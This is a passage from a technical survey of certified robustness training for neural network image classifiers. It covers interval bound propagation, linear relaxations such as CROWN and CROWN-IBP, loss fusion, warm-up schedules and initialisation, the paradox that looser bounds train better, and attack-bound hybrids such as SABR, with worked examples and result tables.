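where w_ji is the weight from input i to hidden unit j and v_j is the weight from that unit to the margin. This is a penalty on absolute weights. Consider the weight from x_1 to h_1. Increasing it raises the clean margin at a rate of 0.5 but the bound at a rate of only 0.4, because the interval widens too. Increasing the weight from x_1 to h_2 lowers the clean margin at a rate of 0.5 and the bound at a rate of 0.6. Compared with ordinary training, the optimiser has less reason to enlarge the first weight and more reason to shrink the second.

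The factor 1 − p corrects the early fading of the gradient in ordinary training. If an example has a clean margin of 10 and its interval has a radius of 12, the ordinary loss has a gradient factor of about 0.00005, but the bound is −2, so the verified loss has a factor of 0.88. The example keeps affecting training until its provable margin is well above zero, and then the penalty fades as well. Multiplying all logits by ten is also no longer a general way to lower the loss. It multiplies the bounds by ten too, which lowers the two-class verified loss only at points where the bound is already positive.

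A hidden unit whose entire interval is below zero outputs zero, so it adds nothing to the radius. Switching units off is therefore another way to tighten the bound, and Mao and colleagues find that certified training produces networks with sparser activations.

### What intervals lose and linear bounds keep

The interval bound of 0.0 combines the lowest value of h_1, which requires x = (0.4, 0.1), with the highest value of h_2, which requires x = (0.6, 0.1). No input has both values of x_1, so no perturbation can produce this margin. Interval bounds give the range of each unit separately and do not account for both units' dependence on x_1.

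A linear relaxation retains this dependence by bounding each unit with a linear function of the inputs instead of two constants. Both ReLUs are active throughout the box, so each can be replaced exactly by its input:

h_1 − h_2 = (x_1 + x_2) − (x_1 − x_2) = 2x_2.

The input x_1 cancels, and the lowest value of 2x_2 in the box is 0.2. The linear bound is therefore exact here. It proves that the network is robust at this input, and its verified loss equals the robust loss of 0.598.

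Unstable ReLUs reintroduce some error. If the input t of a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the relaxation encloses the function between two lines:

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l),

where α is any number from 0 to 1. Double the example's radius to 0.2. The input of the second unit then ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, so the upper line is 0.875t + 0.0875. Substituting this line for h_2 gives

h_1 − h_2 ≥ 0.125x_1 + 1.875x_2 − 0.0875.

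The lowest value of the right-hand side in the box is −0.05. The true lowest margin is 0.0, so the linear bound is no longer exact, but it is still much closer than the interval bound of −0.4.

Linear bounds can be looser than interval bounds. The interval for the second unit's output never extends below zero, but a lower line with α = 1 reaches −0.1. In deeper networks, such errors can outweigh the benefit of tracking shared inputs. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a four-layer network with IBP on MNIST and measured its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3. Interval bounds certified 89.3% of the test images, while CROWN, a standard linear-relaxation verifier, certified 34.7%.

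### How certified training arrived at intervals

The first trainable certificates were more elaborate than IBP. Raghunathan and colleagues worked with networks that have one hidden layer. An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε can lower a margin by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute entries) of the margin's gradient anywhere in the box. In the example with ε = 0.1, that norm is at most 2 whichever units are active, so the margin is at least 0.4 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. In general, finding the largest norm resembles a hard problem in graph theory, so Raghunathan and colleagues instead computed an upper bound on it by solving a semidefinite program, which is a convex problem.

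Solving that program at every training step would be slow, so training uses its dual, a companion minimisation problem. Any choice of the dual's variables gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can adjust them together with the weights. The resulting MNIST network had 95.8% clean accuracy and was proven to keep at least 65% accuracy under any attack of radius 0.1.

Wong and Kolter extended certified training to deeper and convolutional networks. They enclosed each unstable ReLU in a triangle, bounded below by zero and the ReLU's input and above by a straight line, which turned the search for the lowest margin into a linear program. Any feasible solution of the dual program gives a lower bound on the margin, so neither program needs to be solved fully. They showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces a suitable dual solution.

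On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, this raised certified accuracy to 94.2%, with a clean accuracy of 98.2%. Training was slow because the triangles depend on l and u for each hidden neuron, and calculating these bounds directly takes an extra pass for every input dimension and every unstable neuron. Training this small network took about five hours, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) adapted abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, to train networks. The technique tracks a simple shape that contains every value a program could compute, and they made these calculations differentiable so that they could train on them. They offered several shapes with different balances of speed and precision. The simplest, a box, gives the same bounds as IBP.

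Gowal and colleagues then showed that interval bounds alone could outperform the more precise methods, given the right loss and schedule. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, they raised the best certified accuracy from 80.7% to 92.0%. They also reported a rise from 21.8% to 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they later told Zhang and colleagues that they had trained this network with an additional adversarial loss. Without that loss, certified accuracy was about 27%, still above the previous 21.8%.

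Speed was a large part of IBP's appeal. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps, and two minutes with a faster, approximate version of Wong and Kolter's method. IBP was also fast enough for ImageNet64, where Gowal and colleagues certified 6.1% of validation images at 1/255. That score is low, but a constant classifier would achieve only 0.1% with 1,000 classes.

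Interval bounds are very loose on most networks, but training on them changes the network so that they become tighter. Gowal and colleagues checked this by running a solver that needs much more computation on their trained networks. For the MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, the solver raised certified accuracy only from 91.8% to 92.0%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where interval bounds certified 44.1% of the images and the solver 50.0%.

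### CROWN-IBP

Early in training the network has not yet adapted, and loose interval bounds can make the optimisation unstable. Zhang and colleagues proposed CROWN-IBP to get tighter bounds on the margins without the full cost of linear relaxation. It has two passes:

1. A forward pass uses IBP to find an interval for the input of every hidden neuron. These intervals show which ReLUs are unstable and determine their enclosing lines.
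2. A backward pass starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden units. It replaces a unit with its lower line if the weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. It then substitutes the preceding affine layer and repeats the process until only the inputs remain. The minimum over the input box follows directly: each input takes its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if it is negative.

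The full CROWN method also runs a backward pass for every hidden neuron, to get tighter values of l and u. For a network with L layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this method takes about Ln times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. The backward pass in CROWN-IBP takes only about as much computation as one forward pass per class. With five layers of 1,000 neurons and ten classes, that is about 5,000 forward passes for full CROWN and 10 for the CROWN-IBP backward pass. However, CROWN-IBP has looser intervals for the hidden neurons, which make the enclosing lines looser too.

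The objective combines both margin bounds before computing the loss:

m = (1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP,

with β between 0 and 1. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound, so the result still gives an upper bound on the robust loss. For β = 0.5, the example at ε = 0.1 has a bound of 0.1 and a verified loss of 0.644. Zhang and colleagues usually lowered β from 1 to 0 as they increased ε, so that training began with the linear bounds and ended with plain intervals. The exception was CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they kept β at 1 throughout and certified 54.0% of test images.

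### Loss fusion

The cost of CROWN-IBP still grows with the number of classes, because the backward pass must carry a separate set of coefficients for each margin. That is manageable for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but not for the 200 of TinyImageNet. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, removed this dependence with loss fusion, which treats the loss itself as the network's output. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of

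S = 1 + Σ_j exp(−z_j),

and S is a single number however many classes there are. One backward pass gives an upper bound on S, and its logarithm is an upper bound on the robust loss. The exponential is a convex curve, so the straight line joining its values at the ends of an interval is never below it between them. Loss fusion uses these lines just as CROWN-IBP uses the lines around a ReLU.

Fusion can also tighten the bound, because it considers all the rivals together. In the three-class version of the example, IBP gives each margin an interval from 0.0 to 0.8. The sum of the two lines is

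2 − 0.688(z_1 + z_2).

Since z_1 + z_2 is always 0.8, the fused bound on S is 2.449 and the verified loss is 0.896. The robust loss is 0.862, CROWN-IBP without fusion gives 0.970, and plain IBP gives 1.099.

With only two classes, combining rivals gains nothing, and the line adds its own error. The fused loss in the original example is 0.622, compared with 0.598 for CROWN-IBP without fusion. Xu and colleagues prove that the fused loss never exceeds the loss from putting the same margin intervals directly into cross-entropy. If those intervals come from IBP, the fused bound is therefore at least as tight as IBP's, but it can be looser than that of CROWN-IBP without fusion.

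Xu and colleagues measured the time per epoch on four GPUs, using the same batch size for every method on a given dataset. The table gives their results as multiples of ordinary training time. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and ResNeXt and WideResNet are larger standard image classifiers.

| Dataset and network | IBP | CROWN-IBP without fusion | CROWN-IBP with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
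| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 2.2 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| TinyImageNet, CNN-7 | 2.0 | out of memory | 2.9 |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 3.1 | out of memory | 4.8 |

Memory use followed a similar pattern. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, IBP needed 1.6 times as much memory as ordinary training. CROWN-IBP needed 4.6 times as much without fusion and 2.3 times as much with it. These reductions allowed Xu and colleagues to train with linear bounds on TinyImageNet and on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet64.

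Even so, Kaulen and colleagues report that the strongest current methods compute their bounds with plain IBP. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the interval-based verified loss unchanged and adds a term that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained one.

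## Making bounds trainable: schedules, initialisation and the tightness paradox

Interval bounds take little computation, but in a freshly initialised network they are so wide that minimising the verified loss pushes the network towards a constant output. Changes to the training schedule, starting weights and architecture made training on interval bounds practical. It remained puzzling that networks trained on tighter bounds often end up with lower certified accuracy than those trained on interval bounds.

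### Why intervals explode in an untrained network

Many ReLU networks start from Kaiming initialisation, which draws each weight at random with mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. This variance keeps the typical size of the activations steady from layer to layer, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. Interval radii get no such cancellation, since IBP multiplies them by absolute weights. The average absolute value of a Gaussian weight is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so an affine layer multiplies the average radius by

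n · √(2/π) · √(2/n) = 2√(n/π) ≈ 1.13√n.

For a layer with 512 inputs the factor is about 25. The ReLU then halves the average radius. When the weights are random, an interval of radius r is equally likely to be centred at c or −c. After the ReLU, the widths of these two intervals add up to 2r, so the average width falls from 2r to r. The intervals therefore grow by a factor of about 12.8 from one layer to the next.

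For example, in a network with five affine layers of 512 inputs each and an ε of 8/255, the average interval radius grows from 0.8 after the first layer to about 21,000 after the fifth, while the activations keep a typical size of around one. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives such per-layer growth factors for several standard initialisations and checks them on a seven-layer convolutional network. With Gaussian Kaiming weights, the intervals grew by a factor of 13.5 in a layer with 576 inputs per neuron and by 102 in a layer with 32,768.

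Bounds this wide are vacuous, meaning they certify nothing, and following their gradient leads to a useless solution. Biases usually start at or near zero, so scaling all the weights in the example by s scales both the centre and the radius of the margin's interval by about s⁵. As long as the lower bound is negative, shrinking every weight lowers the verified loss. With all weights at zero, ten classes get equal scores and the loss is log 10, or 2.30, compared with a starting value in the tens of thousands. This constant solution is hard to leave because the gradient for each weight has the other layers' weights as factors, so it vanishes near zero.

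Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, deliberately produced such a collapse. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and widened every interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount on each side. Certified accuracy was 85.4% with a widening of 0.01, 80.0% with 1, 45.4% with 3 and 13.4% with 5, which is close to the 11.35% scored by a network that labels every test image a one.

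Training can also make too many neurons inactive, because inactive neurons add no width to the bounds in later layers. No gradient flows back through an inactive neuron, so one that is inactive for every image stays that way unless changes in earlier layers reactivate it. Shi and colleagues found that 91% of the neurons in a CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation were inactive after training at 8/255, and only 7% were active throughout the perturbation region. Shorter warm-up periods made the imbalance worse.

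### Raising ε and moving weight between losses

The main remedy is to start training at ε = 0, where the verified loss equals the clean loss, and raise ε slowly to its target. The network first learns to classify, so many margins are well above zero before the intervals start to widen. Each small increase in ε widens the intervals and pushes the lower bounds on some margins below zero, and the optimiser can correct these without losing what the network has learned about the labels. Gowal and colleagues found this schedule necessary in their experiments.

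In the five-layer example, the average final radius matches the typical activation only when ε is about 0.0000015, less than a thousandth of one step on the 0–255 scale. The early part of the schedule therefore needs very small values of ε. Shi and colleagues increase ε exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that.

The final training radius can exceed the radius used for testing. Gowal and colleagues got their best MNIST results at a test radius of 0.1 from a network trained at 0.2, and at 0.3 from one trained at 0.4. They attribute the benefit to better generalisation. On CIFAR-10 the usual practice was to train at 1.1 times the test radius, but Shi and colleagues found that this helped little.

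Gowal and colleagues also change the weight κ on the clean loss, from 1 at the start to 1/2 at the end. Its effect is easiest to see with two classes. Take an example with a clean margin of zero and a lower bound far below zero, and assume that the clean margin is at the centre of the interval. The logistic loss has a gradient factor of 0.5 at the clean margin and about 1 at the bound. With κ = 0, the objective pushes the centre up and the radius down with equal strength. With κ = 1/2, the factor on the centre is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 and the factor on the radius is 0.5. The label then has one and a half times as much influence as the width, which makes a constant output less attractive. Gowal and colleagues report higher clean accuracy and a better balance between the two scores. (How much such settings matter when every method gets equal tuning is a question for a later section.)

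Slow schedules make training long even though each step takes little compute. Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 3,200 epochs (passes through the training data). Xu and colleagues used 2,000 epochs with CROWN-IBP and loss fusion, 900 of them for warm-up.

### Better starting weights and balanced neurons

Shi and colleagues treated the long warm-up as a search for good starting weights and tried to supply such weights directly. In a layer with n inputs, they draw each weight from a Gaussian with standard deviation √(2π)/n. This keeps the average interval width constant from one hidden layer to the next, since (n/2) · √(2/π) · √(2π)/n = 1. For 512 inputs the standard deviation is 0.0049, compared with 0.0625 under Kaiming initialisation.

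Smaller weights shrink the bounds and the activations by the same factor, so the bounds are no tighter relative to the activations. The radius still grows about 12.8 times as fast as the typical activation in each layer. But the verified loss starts near 2.30 instead of in the tens of thousands, so training does not have to begin by shrinking enormous bounds. Smaller weights also weaken the signal about the input, which Shi and colleagues suggest may harm the earliest phase of training, when ε is still tiny.

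Shi and colleagues next added batch normalisation after every affine layer. It shifts and rescales each neuron's values to mean zero and variance one over a batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. They compute the mean and variance from the unperturbed images and apply the same transformation to the interval bounds. Centring the values near zero leaves fewer intervals entirely below zero. With batch normalisation, the share of inactive neurons fell from 91% to 76%, and the share of active ones rose from 7% to 21%. Earlier certified networks had used batch normalisation only in some layers or not at all.

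Finally, they added two penalties that apply only during warm-up. The first limits interval growth:

L_tight = (1/(τm)) Σ_i ReLU(τ − D_0/D_i),

where D_i is the mean interval width in hidden layer i, D_0 is the width at the input, m is the number of hidden layers and τ is 0.5. A layer adds to the penalty only if its intervals are on average more than twice as wide as the input's. The other penalty compares how much the active and inactive neurons contribute to the mean and variance of the interval centres in each layer. It is zero when both ratios are between 1/2 and 2. The weight on the two penalties falls to zero as ε reaches its target, so the last phase of training minimises the verified loss alone.

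The table shows their results for a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over five runs of 160 epochs. The certificates are computed using only interval bounds.

| Changes to IBP training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 30.6% |
| Batch normalisation in every layer | 46.2% | 33.0% |
| Batch normalisation and new initialisation | 45.4% | 32.4% |
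| Batch normalisation and both penalties | 47.6% | 33.7% |
| All of them | 48.3% | 34.4% |

Batch normalisation accounts for more than half of the total gain. The new initialisation slightly lowers both scores on its own but helps when combined with the penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest that the penalties keep the bounds tight after the effect of the initialisation has worn off.

Their best run certified 35.0% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 33.4% for the 2,000-epoch network of Xu and colleagues, and took about a twentieth of the computing time. On TinyImageNet at 1/255 they certified 17.6% after 80 epochs, compared with an earlier best of 15.9% after 800. But plain IBP with full batch normalisation reached 33.0% on CIFAR-10 and 17.2% on TinyImageNet with these short schedules, so much of the saving came from the architecture.

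### Tighter bounds, worse networks

These methods make loose bounds easier to train on. Tighter bounds seem a more direct solution, because they penalise the network less for weaknesses that do not exist. Jovanović and colleagues tested this by training the same networks with five relaxations. They measured each relaxation's tightness on one ordinarily trained MNIST network by plotting the share of images the relaxation could certify at each perturbation radius and computing the area under the curve.

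Two of the five relaxations are new here. The hybrid relaxation hBox keeps the exact linear relationships through affine layers and stable ReLUs but uses constant bounds, as IBP does, for unstable ReLUs. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and is equivalent to the relaxation of Wong and Kolter. The CROWN-IBP version in this comparison used its linear bounds throughout training instead of switching to intervals. The scores are for convolutional networks, each certified with the same relaxation used to train it.

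| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Continuous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | low |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | high |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | high |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | high |

IBP, the loosest relaxation, gave the best network on both datasets. It did best in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture. The exception was a fully connected network on pictures of clothing, where CROWN-IBP scored 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

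The hBox relaxation is strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies every example that IBP certifies on the same network. The weights with the highest certified accuracy under IBP score at least as well under hBox, so the best achievable score with hBox cannot be lower. Jovanović and colleagues prove this for any pair of relaxations in which one is strictly tighter. Training with hBox must therefore give worse results because it finds worse weights, and Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons why tighter relaxations have this effect.

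The first is discontinuity. A single neuron with output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is a trainable weight, shows the problem. CROWN chooses the lower line for an unstable ReLU by comparing the two ends of its input interval, here w − 1 and w + 1. For w ≤ 0 it uses the constant zero, so the lower bound on the output is 1. For w just above 0 it uses the line x + w, whose lowest value is w − 1, so the bound on the output is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero, although the true minimum, which IBP gives, is 1 on both sides. The gradient beside the jump does not reflect it, so a training step across it can raise the loss sharply.

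The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and track the output bound. Under IBP and hBox, the bound is piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN use lines with slope u/(u − l), where l and u depend on the weights, so each layer adds more products and ratios. For three affine layers with 100 neurons each, the output bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. This is a worst case, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. Measurements on an MNIST network with standard training showed jumps for hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP and none for IBP or DeepZ, consistent with the theory.

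The table alone cannot separate these effects because the relaxations differ in several ways at once. A further experiment with the widened intervals comes closer to separating them. Jovanović and colleagues made the amount of widening jump up and down as the bounds changed, up to a maximum of 1, so all these versions are tighter than a constant widening of 1, which gave 80.0% certified accuracy. With few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 81.8%, so the added tightness outweighed the discontinuities. With a thousand times as many jumps and similar tightness, it fell to 57.0%. The researchers also modified the existing relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but each change tended to worsen another property, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

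In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues give a related explanation based on the smoothness of the loss. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for ten epochs without perturbations and then raised ε to 8/255 over the next 120. Tighter methods started with lower loss: 1.64 for IBP, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP and 0.85 for Wong and Kolter's relaxation. The order later changed, and the best test errors were 73.2% for IBP, 75.8% for CROWN-IBP and 73.9% for Wong and Kolter's relaxation. While ε was rising, the loss of the two tighter methods varied much more along each gradient step than that of IBP, and their successive gradients often pointed in quite different directions.

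A linear relaxation bounds each margin by a function g·x + b, where both g and b depend on the weights. Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the loss gradient can change between two weight settings. Two of the limit's three terms measure how g changes, and both vanish for IBP because its g is always zero. They also designed a relaxation that starts with the same loss as CROWN-IBP but has a smoother landscape. It reached a test error of 70.9%, lower than the other three relaxations. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory assumes continuity, which hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP all lack, but the experiment does not depend on that assumption. In 2026, De Palma still cites smoothness and continuity as the reasons the loosest relaxations train best.

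### How a network can make its intervals tight

IBP also succeeds because the network can adapt to it. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures tightness differently, as the radius of the smallest box containing all reachable outputs divided by the radius that IBP computes. A value of 1 means layer-by-layer intervals lose no precision, and a value near 0 means they are almost useless.

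Two linear layers with weight matrices W_1 and W_2 show why IBP loses tightness. The exact output radii are ε times the row sums of |W_2 W_1|, while IBP uses |W_2||W_1|. In the previous section's example, the first layer computes x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2, and the margin is their difference, 2x_2. The exact radius is 2ε and IBP gives 4ε, so the tightness is 0.5. With random Gaussian weights and n hidden neurons, each entry of W_2 W_1 is a sum of n terms that partly cancel, and the tightness averages about √(π/(2n)). At n = 512 that is 0.055, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Rescaling the weights does not change the tightness, which depends on how much the terms cancel.

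If all weights are non-negative, nothing cancels and the tightness is 1. Intervals can also be exact with mixed signs, but only if the signs of three entries determine the sign of the fourth in every two-by-two block of W_2 W_1. A random block meets this rule only half the time, and a large matrix has a huge number of blocks, so a large random matrix is very unlikely to meet it everywhere.

Training a network towards weights with tight intervals therefore restricts the functions it can represent in practice. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) attribute the low clean accuracy of IBP-trained networks to this restriction, citing the analysis of Mao, Müller and colleagues.

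### Smoothing the loss over the weights

If discontinuity and sensitivity cause the paradox, removing them should make tight relaxations competitive. Balauca and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss L at weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[ L(θ + e) ], where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Averaging turns jumps in the loss into slopes and flattens narrow local minima. Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable if L does not grow too fast. The effect depends strongly on σ. On a small network trained with PGD, a local minimum in the CROWN loss survived at σ = 0.000001 and disappeared at 0.00005. At 0.0005 the loss was almost flat and gave the optimiser little guidance.

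The average has no simple formula, so they estimate its gradient by sampling. One method, called PGPE, draws random changes e_i to the weights and uses

Σ_i e_i · [ L(θ + e_i) − L(θ − e_i) ].

One method compares loss values, so it detects jumps and needs no derivatives. The other, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at a few perturbed weight settings. RGS is up to 40 times faster but less faithful to the theory, because a gradient beside a jump doesn't reflect the jump.

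Balauca and colleagues first tried PGPE on networks with only 5,000 to 7,000 weights and certified them with a complete verifier. IBP beat CROWN in all four combinations of dataset and radius with ordinary gradients, but lost to it in all four with PGPE. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, switching to PGPE lowered IBP's certified accuracy from 37.7% to 34.1% and raised CROWN's from 36.7% to 39.0%. The reversal is less impressive at large radii. At 8/255, PGPE lowered IBP's score from 25.7% to 21.8% and CROWN's from 23.0% to 22.2%, so CROWN overtook IBP only because IBP lost more.

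RGS made it possible to train five-layer networks with about 281,000 weights. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The last row is for a method that mixes attacks with interval bounds, which the next section explains.

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.9% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 29.1% |
| CROWN | 65.4% | 53.2% | – | – |
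| CROWN with RGS | 67.9% | 54.9% | 40.1% | 25.3% |
| CROWN with RGS, starting from the IBP network | – | – | 41.7% | 29.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 67.0% | 53.8% | 44.5% | 29.6% |

At 2/255, CROWN beats IBP by almost eight points even without smoothing, and smoothing adds less than two, so the paradox is largely absent at this radius on this network. Shi and colleagues similarly describe CIFAR-10 at 2/255 as a special case. Their seven-layer network certified 51.3% of images after plain IBP training and 56.4% after training with CROWN-IBP's linear bounds throughout.

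At 8/255, CROWN trained from scratch stays almost four points behind IBP even with smoothing. When Balauca and colleagues started from the IBP-trained weights, further training with smoothed CROWN slightly improved both scores. Good weights for CROWN evidently exist nearby, but training from scratch did not reach them. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large perturbations create so many unstable neurons that a network needs strong regularisation to be certifiable, and that IBP provides it. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the results better than smoothness alone.

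The computation required limits how far anyone can test these ideas. In one experiment, PGPE took 304 GPU-hours to train an MNIST network with about 5,000 weights. RGS only doubles the computation needed for CROWN training, but CROWN itself needed too much for the seven-layer networks that the leading methods use. Such a network reaches 56.0% certified accuracy at 2/255 with plain IBP and 63.2% with MTL-IBP, so a larger network helps more than tighter bounds on a smaller one.

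### What intervals can express

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that accurate networks with tight IBP intervals exist, so poor results with IBP do not mean that there is no such network for training to find. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which, on every box in the region, the interval that IBP computes matches the exact range of f to within δ.

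For two classes, suppose an ideal margin function f stays above 0.1 under every allowed perturbation of every correctly labelled input. With δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that there is a network whose interval bounds stay above 0.05 for all these inputs, so IBP certifies every one. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result from ReLUs to a broad family of activation functions called squashable functions. These existence theorems do not show that gradient descent finds such a network, and Jovanović and colleagues note that trained networks fall far short of this theoretical limit.

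*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proved a result that seems to suggest the opposite. The theorem applies to any feed-forward ReLU network that gives the same output at several different inputs. The smallest box containing those inputs has a smaller box inside it whose interval output still includes the shared value, even if the network never produces that value there.

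The absolute value function is a simple case. It equals 1 at both −1 and 1, and a network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On the smaller box from −0.5 to 0.5, each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 0.5, so IBP gives an upper bound of 1 and a lower bound of 0, although the true maximum is 0.5. By the theorem, every ReLU network that computes |x| exactly has this kind of error on some box.

The same reasoning limits what IBP can certify with as few as three points. Suppose a network with one input has a positive score at 0 and negative scores at −1 and 1. Let a and b be the nearest points on each side of 0 where the score is zero, so the score is positive between them. Since the outputs at a and b are equal, the theorem gives a box strictly between them on which the interval bound is not positive, even though the score is. Enlarging the box within this interval to include 0 cannot tighten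 the bound, so every such network is robust on some box around 0 for which IBP cannot prove it.

The two theorems are compatible because the network is chosen at a different point in each. Baader and colleagues fix the tolerance first and then choose a network that meets it on every box. The limit theorem starts with a network, and the box on which IBP fails depends on that network. This box may extend almost to the decision boundary, where the true margin is smaller than δ. For |x|, some network has interval bounds within 0.001 of the true range on every box between −1 and 1, but no network that computes |x| exactly has exact interval bounds on all of these boxes.

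The limit theorem applies to interval arithmetic, and linear relaxations are not always subject to it. On the box from −0.5 to 0.5, the upper lines for the two ReLUs are 0.5x + 0.25 and −0.5x + 0.25. Their sum is 0.5 everywhere, which is the exact maximum. The positive theorem also holds for hBox, because any relaxation that is never looser than IBP also certifies the networks that IBP certifies. CROWN can be looser than IBP, so the theorem does not automatically extend to it, but it does extend to a verifier that computes both bounds and keeps the tighter one.

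## Losses that combine attacks with bounds

A training loss does not have to be a sound bound, because the certificate comes from a verifier that runs on the finished network and is valid however the weights were trained. Losses can therefore fall between the adversarial loss, which gives accurate networks that verifiers cannot certify, and the verified loss, which gives easily certified networks with poor clean accuracy. Such a loss may miss some harmful perturbations during training, but branch and bound later checks the whole region and certifies only what it can prove.

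The verifier also determines how far the training loss can depart from the verified loss. Interval bounds certify only networks with tight intervals. Branch and bound can split a moderate number of unstable neurons, so training can leave more neurons unstable and use the added flexibility to improve accuracy.

*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) introduced IBP-R, an early method of this type that combines an attack with a penalty on unstable neurons. The attack searches a larger region than the certificate must cover. A ReLU neuron is unstable if interval bounds allow its input to range from l < 0 to u > 0. The triangle that encloses the ReLU on that range has area u|l|/2, and the penalty is the sum of u|l| over all unstable neurons. In the two-neuron example at a radius of 0.2, the second neuron's input ranges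 from −0.1 to 0.7, so it contributes 0.07. At a radius of 0.1, both neurons are stable and the penalty is zero.

IBP-R works well only at small radii. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) lists its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 as 62.0%, compared with 52.9% for plain IBP. At 8/255, IBP does better, with 35.0% compared with 27.9% for IBP-R. Later methods have a parameter that adjusts the loss between a pure attack loss and a pure bound loss, so that one method can suit both radii.

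### A small box around the attack

Müller and colleagues proposed SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions. It computes interval bounds on only part of the perturbation region, in four steps:

1. Run PGD in the full region of radius ε to find an attack point.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Move the attack point to the nearest point within distance ε − τ of the original input. This is the centre of the small box. The box then contains the attack point and stays inside the full region.
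4. Propagate intervals from the small box and insert the resulting margin bounds into cross-entropy.

In the two-neuron example, the input is (0.5, 0.2), ε is 0.1 and the margin is 2x_2 throughout the region. The attack lowers x_2 to 0.1 and leaves x_1 unchanged, since x_1 does not affect the margin. It ends at (0.5, 0.1), where the margin is 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the third step moves the centre to (0.5, 0.15), and the small box has a radius of 0.05. The first hidden unit then ranges from 0.55 to 0.75 and the second from 0.25 to 0.45. The margin bound is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.644, between the adversarial loss of 0.598 and the verified loss of 0.693.

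For λ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, the small box is a twentieth as wide as the full region in each of 3,072 dimensions, so it covers about 10^−3997 of the region's volume. The bound is valid only for the small box. Training can still work because the box lies where the attack found the highest loss, and because shrinking its intervals tends to shrink the intervals of the full region too.

Shrinking the box also weakens the pressure on the intervals more than proportionally. In an affine layer, halving the input width halves the output width, but the effect of a ReLU layer depends on the box's size. A very small box leaves almost every neuron stable. Active neurons keep their radius and inactive ones have a radius of zero, so the average radius is multiplied by the share of active neurons. A very large box makes almost every neuron unstable, and the average radius only halves. In an IBP-trained network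 that Müller and colleagues examined, about 26% of neurons were active at a typical image, so each ReLU layer would shrink a tiny box to about a quarter of its radius. They prove that the average output radius grows more than proportionally with the input radius whenever negative interval centres are more common than positive ones.

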